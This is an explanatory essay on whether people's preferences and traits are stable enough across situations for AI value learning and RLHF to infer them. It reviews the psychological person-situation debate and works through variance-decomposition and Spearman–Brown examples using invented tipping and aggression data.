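# Are human preferences stable enough across situations to learn from variation?

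## What does it mean to learn a person's values from varied situations?

Learning a person's values from varied situations means watching the same person act in many circumstances, or answer questions worded in many ways, and looking for what stays constant. Psychologists study personality this way, and some AI researchers hope to teach machines what people want by similar means. The method assumes that something in a person stays constant, and that an observer can tell it apart from the effects of circumstance and chance.

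Suppose Ann tips 24 per cent when she eats with friends and 8 per cent when she eats alone. An observer who saw only one kind of dinner would call her generous or mean, and would attribute to Ann something that partly depends on her company. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a guide to the statistics of language examinations, describes the same mistake in school testing. A pupil at a noisy school loses marks to the noise at every test. Because the loss is the same each time, it doesn't look like random error, and the examiner mistakes it for part of the pupil's true ability. The examiner can detect the effect of noise only by running tests in quiet rooms too.

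The basic inference is therefore to compare the same person's behaviour across different situations and attribute to the person whatever stays constant. The size of Ann's tips changes, so the constant must be something that explains her tipping. She may care what her friends think of her, or she may believe that a waiter who looks after a large table has earned more. Both explanations fit her behaviour so far, and formal proofs show that there are limits to how well behaviour alone can distinguish between such explanations.

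### Preferences, values, traits and situations

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, which shows in a choice or an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, comparative evaluations. It also recounts economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices alone, without mentioning mental states. By that definition, Ann has one preference when she tips in company and another when she tips alone, with no underlying evaluation to find. Most economists did not adopt Samuelson's definition, and anyone who hopes to learn Ann's values can't adopt it either, because they have to treat her tips as evidence of a mental evaluation.

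A value is a broad standard, such as honesty or security, by which a person judges many options in many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, one of which is that they "transcend specific actions and situations", unlike attitudes and norms, which concern particular things. Stability is therefore part of the definition, and a definition cannot show that people actually have values in this sense. Schwartz's account still allows behaviour to vary, because a value influences action only where the context makes it relevant, and most acts bear on several values that the person has to trade off against one another. Someone with a fixed order of values could still tip differently from one meal to the next, because different values are relevant each time.

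A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, feel or choose in a certain way, on which people differ. Krahé, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, separates two uses of the word. Some psychologists use a trait name to summarize what a person has already done, so someone who never has money to give can't count as generous, and someone who never meets danger can't count as brave. Others mean a latent disposition that shows when the situation calls for it. This allows such people to be generous or brave, but the observer has to know which situations call for the trait. A person's traits can also differ from their values, as when a habitual miser sincerely admires generosity.

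The situation is the set of circumstances in which a person acts or answers, including how a question is put. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, distinguish describing situations by places and activities, such as a dining hall or an arithmetic test, from describing them by psychological features, such as receiving criticism. The same feature can occur in many places, so knowing how someone responds to it helps predict their behaviour in places the observer has never visited. The wrong description can hide a pattern. Suppose Ann eats at two restaurants, each time with friends on half her visits, and her tips average 16 per cent at both. Sorting the tips by restaurant would hide any difference between how she tips with friends and how she tips without them. In simulated data from Lakey (2016), *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*,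 the same sixteen scores show a strong pattern when people and situations are grouped into classes one way, and none when they are grouped another way.

### How AI systems use behaviour and ratings

People guess each other's goals from their actions every day, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats this as an informal version of a machine learning technique. The general aim is value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence instead of being given a fixed goal. The entry on value learning at LessWrong, an online forum, credits the idea to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. His system would consider many possible accounts of what is worth pursuing, give each a probability based on its experience so far, and act on the weighted average.

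Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer a person's values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each state or action a number, and the machine learns to collect a high total. The inverse method starts from a person's actions and works back to a reward function that would explain them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that finding the right reward function depends on having the right model of the human. Several earlier methods allow for people's uncertainty and mistakes but still assume that the person's way of acting stays fixed over time.

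Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting large language models to human wishes, works from judgements instead of demonstrations. A rater cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can say which of two paragraphs is better, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a three-part system. The standard formula for the reward model, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, is

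P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The formula has a place for the prompt and the answers but none for who the rater was, how tired, or which answer came first on the screen. Whatever those things do to the ratings either leaks into the scores or passes for chance.

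*What is ambitious value learning?* considers an extreme case in which researchers could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and record what the person does. A commenter objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as they are today and counting all their experiences so far as part of them. But the author granted that if new experiences also create new people with new values, the search for a person's true utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) is doomed. That seems right, and it applies to more ordinary variation too, because the method needs situations that differ without changing the person in them.

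### Same choice, same rank, same rule

"Stable" can mean that a person makes the same choice everywhere. Krahé calls this absolute consistency, and Ann lacks it. Hardly anyone defends it as a standard. Krahé cites the view that it is a straw man that even people who believe in traits reject, and most people would not say that someone who was equally cheerful at funerals and parties had firm values.

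Stability can also mean that people keep their rank among others, which Krahé calls relative consistency. Diners might all tip more in company than alone, but they are consistent in this sense if the most generous diner in company is also the most generous alone. Psychologists have usually measured this kind of consistency, but it describes a group. Krahé imagines four people, two of whom change a lot between situations and two of whom hardly change. Their order changes, so a researcher who looked only at the order might call all four inconsistent. How a person ranks their own values is a separate matter. *Stick to your role!*, a study of values in language models, contrasts whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does with whether he always values tradition more than benevolence. For an assistant that serves only Jack, the second comparison is the useful one, since it bears on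 which values he would give up for which.

The stable thing can instead be a rule that links situations to choices. Mischel and Shoda write such rules in the form "if A then she X, but if B then she Y", and a person's lasting pattern of them is an if–then profile. Krahé calls this kind of stability coherence. Ann does not make the same choice everywhere, but if she leaves 24 per cent with friends and 8 per cent alone month after month, her rule is stable. An observer who knows the rule can predict her next tip better than one who knows only that she averages 16 per cent.

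But any record of behaviour fits some rule if the conditions are narrow enough ("8 per cent on wet Tuesdays"). A rule is therefore evidence about Ann only if it holds when the same kind of situation recurs.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Verhelst writes each observed score as a sum of five parts. With situations in place of test questions, it reads:

score = average + person + situation + person-by-situation interaction + error

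The person part is how far someone's average across all situations is above or below the general average. The situation part is how far a situation raises or lowers everyone. The interaction is how far a person's behavior in a particular situation differs from what those two parts predict, and error is chance variation. Here are the tips left by Ann and another diner, Ben, as percentages of the bill.

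| | With friends | Alone | With parents | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Average of both | 19 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The general average is 14. Ann's person part is +2 and Ben's is −2. The situation parts are +5 for friends, −4 for eating alone and −1 for parents. For Ann among friends these add up to 14 + 2 + 5 = 21, but she left 24, so 3 points remain. Lakey's formula for the interaction gives the same figure in one step: the score, minus the person's average, minus the situation's average, plus the general average, or 24 − 16 − 19 + 14 = 3. Ann's remainders for the three situations are +3, −4 and +1. Ben's are −3, +4 and −1, because with only two people the remainders in each situation must add up to zero.

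Measured by the squares of these departures, the situation accounts for 52.5 per cent of the variation in the table, the person for 15 per cent and the remainder for 32.5 per cent. Ann is more generous than Ben on average, but this difference accounts for less than a sixth of the variation, and Ben leaves more when they eat alone.

The remainder mixes interaction with error. Ann's remainder of −4 when alone may be her rule, or she may have been short of change that evening. The table has only one number for that cell, so arithmetic cannot separate the two, but the observer can by watching her eat alone again. If Ann has not changed in between, the average, the person part, the situation part and the interaction are the same on both evenings, so subtracting one tip from the other leaves only the difference between the two errors. If she leaves 8 or 9 per cent on every solitary visit, the remainder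 of −4 is a rule. If it was chance, and the other parts are right, her solitary tips will settle around the sum of those parts, 14 + 2 − 4 = 12 per cent.

The column for parents has a further problem, because Ann eats with her parents and Ben with his, so they were never in quite the same situation. Lakey uses parents to illustrate that nobody can separate the effect of a situation from a person's particular response to it unless at least some people meet the same situations. An AI system that watches each user only in that user's own life has the same problem. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* cites calls from personality researchers for studies that follow people through several situations over time and use more than one method of measurement.

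### Correlation and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely people's standing on one measure matches their standing on another. Suppose tips with friends and tips alone correlate at 0.5. Then people who tip one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean with friends will, on average, tip half a standard deviation above the mean when alone. Correlation ignores the general level, so it could still be a perfect 1 if being with friends raised everybody's tip by ten points. Psychologists measure cross-situational consistency this way, and Mischel and Shoda note that the correlation is typically low for single behaviours.

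Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that is not random error. At a reliability of 0.8, one-fifth of that variation is noise. Verhelst equates reliability with the correlation between people's scores and their scores on an independent repeat of the same test. Because the repeat uses the same questions, a person's particular response to a particular question recurs and counts as real variation. It doesn't recur when the questions are new, so it then behaves like error. A measure can therefore be highly reliable for the situations in which someone took it and still predict poorly in others.

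Averaging over many situations helps with part of this. When an observer averages each person's behaviour over n situations drawn at random, the expected correlation with an average over n new ones is

person / (person + (interaction + error) / n)

where each word stands for the variance of that part, its average squared size. If the person variance is 1 and the other two together come to 9, one situation gives a correlation of 0.1 and thirty-six give 0.8. But the averaging gets there by cancelling Ann's rule along with the noise. Mischel and Shoda compare it to climate figures, which correctly report that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles and are not much use for tomorrow's weather.

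A learner can infer little from a large situation part about how Ann differs from Ben. A value that everybody holds equally would not appear in the person part, because people would not differ on it. It would appear in the general average, or in the situation part if it applied only in some situations. A system that fits one reward function to many raters relies mainly on the average and the situation part. To learn what Ann in particular values, and to apply a single description of her to unobserved situations, a learner needs the person part to be large compared with interaction and error. If the interaction is large instead, the learner can still predict her, but only after seeing her more than once in the same kind of situation, and only with a description of situations that includes the features she responds to.

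## How consistent is a person's behaviour from one situation to the next?

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. Their book *Studies in Deceit* (1928) covers tests in classrooms, at home, in athletic contests and at party games. In one classroom test, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. They detected cheating by comparing the marked papers with the copies. Another test let children pocket coins from a puzzle box. A child who cheated in one way was only somewhat more likely than other children to cheat in another, and the average correlation between kinds of test was about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of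 habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation.

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb got a lower figure a year later. As Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp to see how outgoing they were. He kept daily records of their behaviour, including how much of the time each boy talked at meals and how much he played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. This shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology.

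### The personality coefficient

Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation between 0.20 and 0.30 that researchers found whenever they compared a trait score from a questionnaire with something the person did outside questionnaires. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes him as calling this correlation persistent. Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in another, so even at 0.40 a trait score leaves 84 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

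Hartshorne and May correlated one act with another, while Mischel's coefficient is the correlation between an act and answers to a questionnaire, in which people in effect summarize many past occasions. A summary ought to predict an act better than another single act does. But both kinds of correlation were low, and the debate mostly treated them as the same upper limit on how well behaviour can be predicted.

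*The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder published by W. W. Norton, reports that critics of traits concluded from this ceiling that situations must matter more than personality, and that everyday judgements of character are therefore largely mistaken. Mischel says that many readers took his book as an attack on the whole field, but he claimed that psychologists had been looking for constancy in the wrong place.

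### Are situations any stronger?

Critics had often measured the effect of situations by subtraction. If a trait explained 16 per cent of the variation in some behaviour, they credited the other 84 per cent to the situation. But that remainder also contains error, the effects of other traits, and people's particular responses to particular situations. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) measured the effect of situations directly, by converting the results of some of the most famous experiments in social psychology into correlations.

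| What differed between participants | What the experimenters measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was fun | Change of attitude to the task | −0.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping a stranger in distress | −0.39 |
| Number of other bystanders | Helping in an emergency | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying orders to give electric shocks | 0.42 |
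| Closeness of the person giving orders | Obeying orders to give electric shocks | 0.36 |

These effects are about the size of Nisbett's ceiling for traits, and they come from experiments famous for showing how much situations matter. Ordinary experiments find smaller effects. Funder's textbook chapter cites a large review that put the typical situational effect at 0.21, with about two-thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36. The estimate for bystanders has also shrunk as evidence accumulated. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis of research up to 2010, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a standardized difference of −0.35. This is equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.17 if the compared groups are equal in size.

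So the fact that traits predict behaviour weakly is not evidence that situations predict it strongly. Comparisons between the two are limited because the correlation in an experiment depends on which two conditions the experimenter chose, and a more extreme pair would usually give a higher correlation. Funder also warns against assuming that a larger effect of the person means a smaller effect of the situation, since both can be large at once.

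The textbook chapter also argues that a correlation of 0.40 is large enough to be useful, since it allows 70 per cent correct predictions where guessing would give 50. The 70 per cent figure holds when the trait and the outcome are both yes-or-no and each divides people in half. If 0.40 is the correlation between two continuous, normally distributed measures, and the forecaster predicts only who will fall above the middle, the figure is 63 per cent. Either level of accuracy could help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is much less help in predicting what one particular person will do tomorrow.

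### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein objected that a single act is a poor measure of how sociable a person is. One sum would be a poor test of a pupil's arithmetic for the same reason. In a 1979 paper subtitled "On Predicting Most of the People Much of the Time", he reported four studies that used people's own reports, other people's ratings and objective records of behaviour. He averaged each person's records over a set of days and correlated the averages with those from another set. The correlations were low for single days and rose to high levels as he included more days.

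A standard formula from the theory of testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how far they should climb. It is the earlier formula for averages over several situations, rewritten in terms of r, the correlation between two single acts. Two averages of k acts each should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.20, the formula gives 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, for ten acts and 5 / 5.8, or about 0.86, for twenty-five. The correlation between an average of k acts and one new act is the square root of the product of r and the formula's result.

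| Acts averaged | Correlation with an average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The values in the last column cannot exceed the square root of r, here 0.45, however many acts the observer has seen. Averaging improves the observer's estimate of the person, but the observer is still predicting a single act, which is affected by noise and its own circumstances. This limit also explains the size of Mischel's coefficient. If single acts correlate at about 0.20, even a perfect questionnaire would correlate with any one of them at only 0.45, and real questionnaires are imperfect.

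### Repeats of one situation and samples of many

The formula assumes that any two acts correlate equally well. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) challenged that assumption with a study at a college in the American Midwest. Students helped choose which behaviours counted as conscientious for them, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library, and observers recorded each behaviour repeatedly over a semester. Averaging over the repeats raised the typical correlation of a behaviour with itself at a later time from about 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the typical correlation between different behaviours only from about 0.08 to 0.13.

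An invented example shows how this result and Epstein's can both be sound. Suppose that, after removing the general effect of situations, 20 per cent of the variation in some behaviour comes from the person, 30 per cent from the person-by-situation interaction and 50 per cent from error. Two single acts would then correlate at 0.20 across different situations and at 0.50 within the same situation, where each person's interaction with the situation is the same both times.

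An observer now averages 25 repeats of the behaviour in one situation. This divides the error by 25, from 50 to 2, and the average correlates at 50/52, or 0.96, with the average of another 25 repeats in the same situation. With 25 repeats in a different situation, the correlation is only 20/52, or 0.38. More repeats could not raise it above 0.40, because repeating a situation does not reduce the interaction. If the observer instead averages one act from each of 25 different situations, both interaction and error shrink, and the correlation with an average over 25 new situations is 0.86.

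Epstein averaged over days, and a person's days bring a changing mix of situations, so his averages cancelled some of the interaction as well as the error. Mischel and Peake averaged over repeats of the same behaviour, which cancelled only the error. Their own data can also support Epstein's side. If their 19 measures of conscientiousness correlate at 0.13 on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of all 19. Epstein replied to them in *The stability of confusion* (1983).

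In the college study, students who thought of themselves as consistent tended to repeat their behaviour when a very similar situation recurred. But how consistent they thought they were was unrelated to how much their behaviour varied from one type of situation to another. A person who says "I'm always careful about my work" may therefore be right only about one type of situation, such as working in the library.

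Some real averages behave differently from those in the invented example. For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (1984), Diener and Larsen gave 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students rated how they felt and noted whether they were alone or with others, and working or at leisure. They made 3,512 reports, about 84 each.

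Students who felt more pleasant on average in company also tended to feel more pleasant alone. The correlation was 0.58, or 0.72 after correction for measurement error. Diener and Larsen applied the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the corrected figure and estimated that reports from two single moments, one in company and one alone, would correlate at only 0.10. Some students were therefore consistently happier than others, but any one pair of reports would barely show it.

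Averaging raised the correlations much less for some other ratings. How sociable students felt on average in company correlated at 0.10 with how sociable they felt alone, though each average was based on roughly twenty reports. For physical activity, the correlation was 0.11 between company and solitude but 0.58 between novel and typical situations. Satisfaction with life was far more consistent, with correlations above 0.90 between averages in every pair of situations and estimated correlations of 0.44 to 0.70 for single moments. It is also the rating most like an overall evaluation. Students answered the same question dozens of times in six weeks, so the consistency may partly reflect a judgement they had formed once and then repeated.

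Diener and Larsen also found that stability over time and consistency across situations are more closely related than Mischel and Peake's results suggest. Across 32 ratings the two correlated at 0.81, so the feelings that were stable from one half of the study to the other were mostly the ones that were consistent across situations. Some students were also steadier than others, and those whose averages changed little between being with others and being alone also tended to change little between work and leisure.

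### Where the debate stands

Douglas Kenrick and David Funder (1988) reviewed the sceptical hypotheses that the debate had produced. Two acquaintances of the same person agree about her much better than chance, which rules out the most extreme hypothesis, that traits exist only in the eye of the beholder. Shared stereotypes could produce some of this agreement, but not all of it, because people who know her agree better than strangers do. The evidence about averages and situational effects contradicted the claim that traits relate too weakly to behaviour to matter. Kenrick and Funder still accepted part of the critics' case. They concluded that anyone predicting from traits has to allow for bias in how people judge traits, for the situation, and for interactions between the person and the situation.

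Funder wrote in 2009 that the person-situation debate had ended as a serious scientific conversation decades earlier, and that traits are real and predict important outcomes in people's lives. In his 2004 retrospective, Mischel accepted that people differ reliably on average on virtually any dimension, and he called it futile to argue over whether persons or situations explain more variance. Furr notes in the encyclopedia entry *Person-Situation Debate* that later studies found evidence for both sides in the same data. People changed their behaviour between situations, while the differences between people's average behaviour stayed stable.

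Mischel and Funder still disagreed about the variation that averaging removes. Mischel thought much of it was chance but some formed lasting if–then patterns. Funder replied that such patterns are hard to detect because they have to be found in the variation left after accounting for general tendencies. He pointed to a study in which the stability of people's average tendencies was about 0.80 and that of their individual patterns about 0.30, the same value as the old personality coefficient.

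Later work has estimated how much of the variation comes from the person, the situation and the interaction between them. Lakey reviews questionnaires that asked people how anxious they would be in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons. Across 22 samples, the person accounted for 8 per cent of the variance, the situation for 7 per cent and the interaction for 17 per cent. When Dutch students and their peers reported on the five broad traits psychologists most often measure, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, the person and the interaction each accounted for about 20 per cent and the situation for about 12 per cent. Excluding the situation's general effect leaves about 88 per cent of the variance. The person accounts for 20 of those 88 points, so single reports from two situations should correlate at about 0.23. Hartshorne and May had found the same correlation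 among schoolchildren.

Skill carries over between situations better than anxiety does. In a warfare video game that people played with one teammate after another, the individual player accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in objective scores and the particular pairing for 35 per cent.

The pattern is the same when people report on themselves several times a day. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that differences between people make up 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary expressions of the five traits. The rest is variation within people. The shares were higher in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, at 31 to 55 per cent for behaviours and 54 to 67 per cent for experiences. Older people may be more consistent, or their days may vary less, but the shares alone don't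 show which.

In *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, Dutriaux, Clark and colleagues (2023) asked 442 people how regularly they did each of 80 things, from eating fruit to skipping lectures, when they had the chance. People differed reliably in their average regularity for good habits and for bad ones, but the pattern across situations also differed greatly from person to person.

### What an observer can predict

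The between-person share of variance is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen moments from the same person. For shares of 18 to 33 per cent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a person's average over 25 moments should correlate at 0.85 to 0.92 with their average over the next 25. Even an average over unlimited moments can correlate with a single new moment at no more than 0.42 to 0.57. A learner that has only a general description of a person can therefore predict that person's average well but a single act poorly.

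Even a person's average behaviour is a reliable guide only while their mix of situations stays the same. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish the situations a person meets from how the person interprets them, but records of daily life combine the two. Funder mentions preliminary research in which people high in neuroticism (a proneness to negative emotion) were more often in situations that tend to provoke frustration and hostility. Some of a person's apparent consistency may therefore come from surroundings that stay the same. If Ann's friends moved away and she began to eat alone every night, her earlier average of 16 per cent would overstate every tip by about eight percentage points.

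Consistency also depends on which behaviour is measured. According to Funder's textbook chapter, people are fairly consistent in how loudly they talk and how much they gesture, but goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation. This complicates learning a person's values, because goal-directed behaviour is better evidence of what they want.

These studies measured acts, feelings and reported habits, and a low correlation between acts does not show that the values behind them are unstable. A child who copies answers but leaves the coins alone may hold one steady view about stealing and another about school tests. But the low correlation does limit how much we can infer from a single act about a person's general standard, whether or not they have one. An assistant also has to make its choices one at a time. After months of watching Ann, it could estimate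 her total tips for the coming year quite closely, provided she keeps eating with the same people, but it would still need to know who is at the table to choose tonight's tip.

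## What stays the same in a person whose behaviour changes with the situation?

Knowing who is at the table helps predict Ann's tip only if she responds to her company in much the same way each time. Psychologists have two main accounts of what lasts in someone whose behaviour changes as hers does. Mischel, whose 1968 critique started the debate about traits, and Yuichi Shoda later argued that what lasts is a set of if–then rules. William Fleeson describes a trait as the distribution of a person's behaviour over days or weeks, meaning the range of ways they act and how often they act in each.

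Mischel and Shoda list five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting events, expectations, feelings, goals and values, and plans and skills. A feature of the situation, such as criticism, activates some of these units, which activate others and so produce behaviour. The connections between the units stay the same, so a person acts differently when the features change and similarly when they return. According to Mischel, computer simulations of such networks produce both stable if–then profiles and stable differences in average behaviour. The model can therefore account for both findings, though other models might too.

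Values are only one of the five ingredients, so an if–then rule is not a value. A boy who lashes out whenever another child asks him to play may dislike company, or he may want friends but expect mockery. In the second case, his behaviour would change if he stopped expecting mockery, even though his values stayed the same.

### The summer camp

The best-known evidence for stable profiles comes from a study by Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) at a residential summer camp. The children, aged 7 to 13, were there to be treated for behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

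The researchers first had to decide what counted as the same situation. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions that people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult. They then chose five situations that they could record as they happened. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased or threatened the camper, an adult warned him, or an adult gave him "time out" from the group. In the two pleasant ones, another child approached him in a friendly way or an adult praised him.

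For each situation, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations a child's rate of a behaviour was above or below the average for the whole camp. This removes the general effect of the situation, such as most children being more aggressive when teased. Here are invented verbal aggression scores for two boys, Leo and Max.

| Situation | Leo | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Another child teases him | 0.5 | 0.5 |
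| An adult warns him | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| An adult gives him time out | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Another child approaches him in a friendly way | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| An adult praises him | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both boys are half a standard deviation more aggressive than the norm, and a learner given only this information would treat them alike. But a counsellor who wanted to avoid an outburst would need to be careful about warning Leo and sending other children over to Max. Real children at the camp showed similarly contrasting patterns. One was more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult warned him and below it when another child approached him. Another was most aggressive when a child approached him in a friendly way.

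To test whether the profiles lasted, the researchers divided each child's encounters into two separate sets, drew a profile from each and correlated the two. If the ups and downs in a profile were due only to chance, these correlations would average zero. Mischel and Shoda report statistically significant averages for all four behaviours: 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk.

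### How much of a profile is noise?

A correlation over five situations is a very rough measure for any one child. Even if two profiles were unrelated, their correlation would typically be about 0.5 above or below zero. The second of the two real children had a profile stability of 0.49, which chance alone could easily produce. The averages over many children are much better evidence.

If both sets of encounters are equally noisy, an average correlation of 0.47 means that a little less than half of the variation in a profile is stable. Combining the two sets should raise the reliability to about 0.64, by the Spearman–Brown formula. For friendly talk, the same calculation gives only 0.32, so most of the variation in that profile would still be noise after 167 hours of observation. Funder's estimate of 0.30 for the stability of individual patterns is within the range found at the camp.

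People vary even when their situation hardly changes. Koriat, Undorf and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, had 57 people answer 132 true-or-false questions about themselves five times over two sessions. People sometimes changed their answers, but they were more likely to repeat the ones they had given more confidently and quickly the first time. A learner could use confidence and speed as simple clues to which answers are mostly noise.

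A researcher who uses the wrong categories can also miss a rule that the person does follow, so a failed test doesn't prove that the person has no rule. If the researcher chooses the categories after seeing the data, they can find a rule that doesn't exist.

The camp study is fairly well protected against this, because its categories came from the campers' and staff's own descriptions. A harder test used only the three unpleasant situations. Average stability was still 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance. This means many children responded to teasing, warnings and punishment in lastingly different ways. Stability fell to 0.08 for whining and was 0.20 for friendly talk, neither of which was statistically significant.

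Other research suggests that the boundaries between situations are real but blurred. In a pilot study reported in *Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016), a man wore a small camera for just over an hour after waking, and nine judges marked where in the video they thought his situation changed. They roughly agreed on about ten situations, such as feeding the dogs and driving to work, though some judges saw many more changes than others. When other judges rated short clips, the ratings of two clips from the same situation correlated at 0.35, and those from different situations at 0.22. A learner whose categories are this blurred will probably underestimate how stable people's rules are.

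Both sets of encounters in the camp study also came from the same summer and the same group of children, a weakness that better categories would not fix. If one boy did most of the teasing Leo suffered, Leo's "response to teasing" may be his response to that boy and might not recur at school.

Some people may not have much of a rule. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the earlier study of conscientiousness among 63 college students, they found that average profile stability was nearly 0.5 for students who thought of themselves as consistent and close to zero for those who did not.

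### A trait as a range of behaviour

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which people carry a small electronic device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate how well each of five traits, such as extraversion, describes what they are doing at that moment. After enough ratings, the researcher can see how often each person acts at each level of each trait, without anyone having to classify the situations.

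In a typical study, these ratings of one person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages varied from each other. They also varied about as much as ratings of happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing states. Fleeson and Gallagher concluded from fifteen later studies that the typical person regularly shows most levels of most traits (recounted in Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022, *How Stable, Really?*). Yet Fleeson found correlations of around 0.9 between people's averages in one week and their averages in another.

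*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* followed 136 people aged 60 to 91 in Switzerland for ten days. Twice a day they rated their recent experiences, such as how calm or anxious they had been, and each evening they marked which of 50 listed behaviours they had done. The researchers then compared the two halves of the study. The table gives the range across the five traits.

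| | Share of variance between people | Stability of a person's average | Stability of a person's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences | 54–67% | 0.91–0.96 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Behaviours | 31–55% | 0.43–0.83 | 0.24–0.34 |

The high correlations for average experiences are almost exactly what averaging alone would produce. Each half of the study contains about ten ratings per person, and for shares of 54 to 67 per cent the Spearman–Brown formula predicts correlations of 0.92 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.9 between weeks is therefore compatible with large swings from hour to hour and is not evidence against if–then rules.

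The formula works less well for behaviours. With about five evenings in each half, it predicts correlations of 0.69 to 0.86, but the actual correlations were 0.43 for neurotic behaviours, such as giving in to a bad habit when nervous, and 0.44 for disagreeable ones. One possible reason is that a visit from relatives or a bad cold lasts several days, which makes neighbouring days more alike than distant ones. The study also measured experiences with broad adjectives and behaviours with specific acts, which may explain some of the difference between the results for experiences and behaviours.

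How much a person varies is somewhat stable, especially for experiences. Part of this stability may come from the rating scale, because people whose average is near the bottom have little room to vary, and someone who always reports no anxiety doesn't vary at all.

A distribution shows how widely a person's behaviour ranges, but not when each kind of behaviour occurs. A diner who tips 8 per cent with friends, 24 per cent alone and 16 per cent with parents has the same average and spread as Ann but the opposite rule. Fleeson accepts that traits cannot explain why a person acts differently on different occasions, and he wants psychologists to study people's reactions to situations as well. The two accounts are compatible, and a learner could fall back on the distribution when it doesn't know what kind of situation the person is in.

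### Predicting one person at a time

If people have different rules, a model fitted to one person should predict what that person does next. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, tested this with 104 people of college age, who filled in 5,971 reports, about 57 each. They used three machine-learning methods to predict each person's later loneliness, procrastination and studying from that person's earlier reports. The predictors included moods, personality states, situations, and time, such as the hour and the day of the week.

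In their extended discussion of the results, Beck and Jackson report accurate predictions of loneliness and procrastination in data that the models had not seen. For most people, both personal and situational features helped, and the most useful features varied greatly from person to person. In a separate article, they conclude that each person's personality has its own structure, which is sensitive to the situations that person meets. *Momentary structures of personality* (Lee and Beck, 2026) also allows for change within a person, using networks that vary over time.

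Both 2022 findings need careful reading. If someone is lonely in one report out of ten, a model that always predicts "not lonely" will be right 90 per cent of the time, so the useful comparison is with a model based only on how often the person is lonely. Differences between people in which features matter can also arise by chance. A model fitted to 57 reports with many overlapping predictors may select the time of day for one person and who they are with for another, even if both people respond to the same thing. The differences are convincing to the extent that they recur in new data from the same people.

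The Situated Assessment Method is quicker because it asks people about many situations in one sitting. Dutriaux and colleagues used it to study 80 habits. Participants rated how regular each habit was, how consistent its circumstances were, how automatic it felt, how rewarding it was immediately and in the long term, and how conflicted they felt about it.

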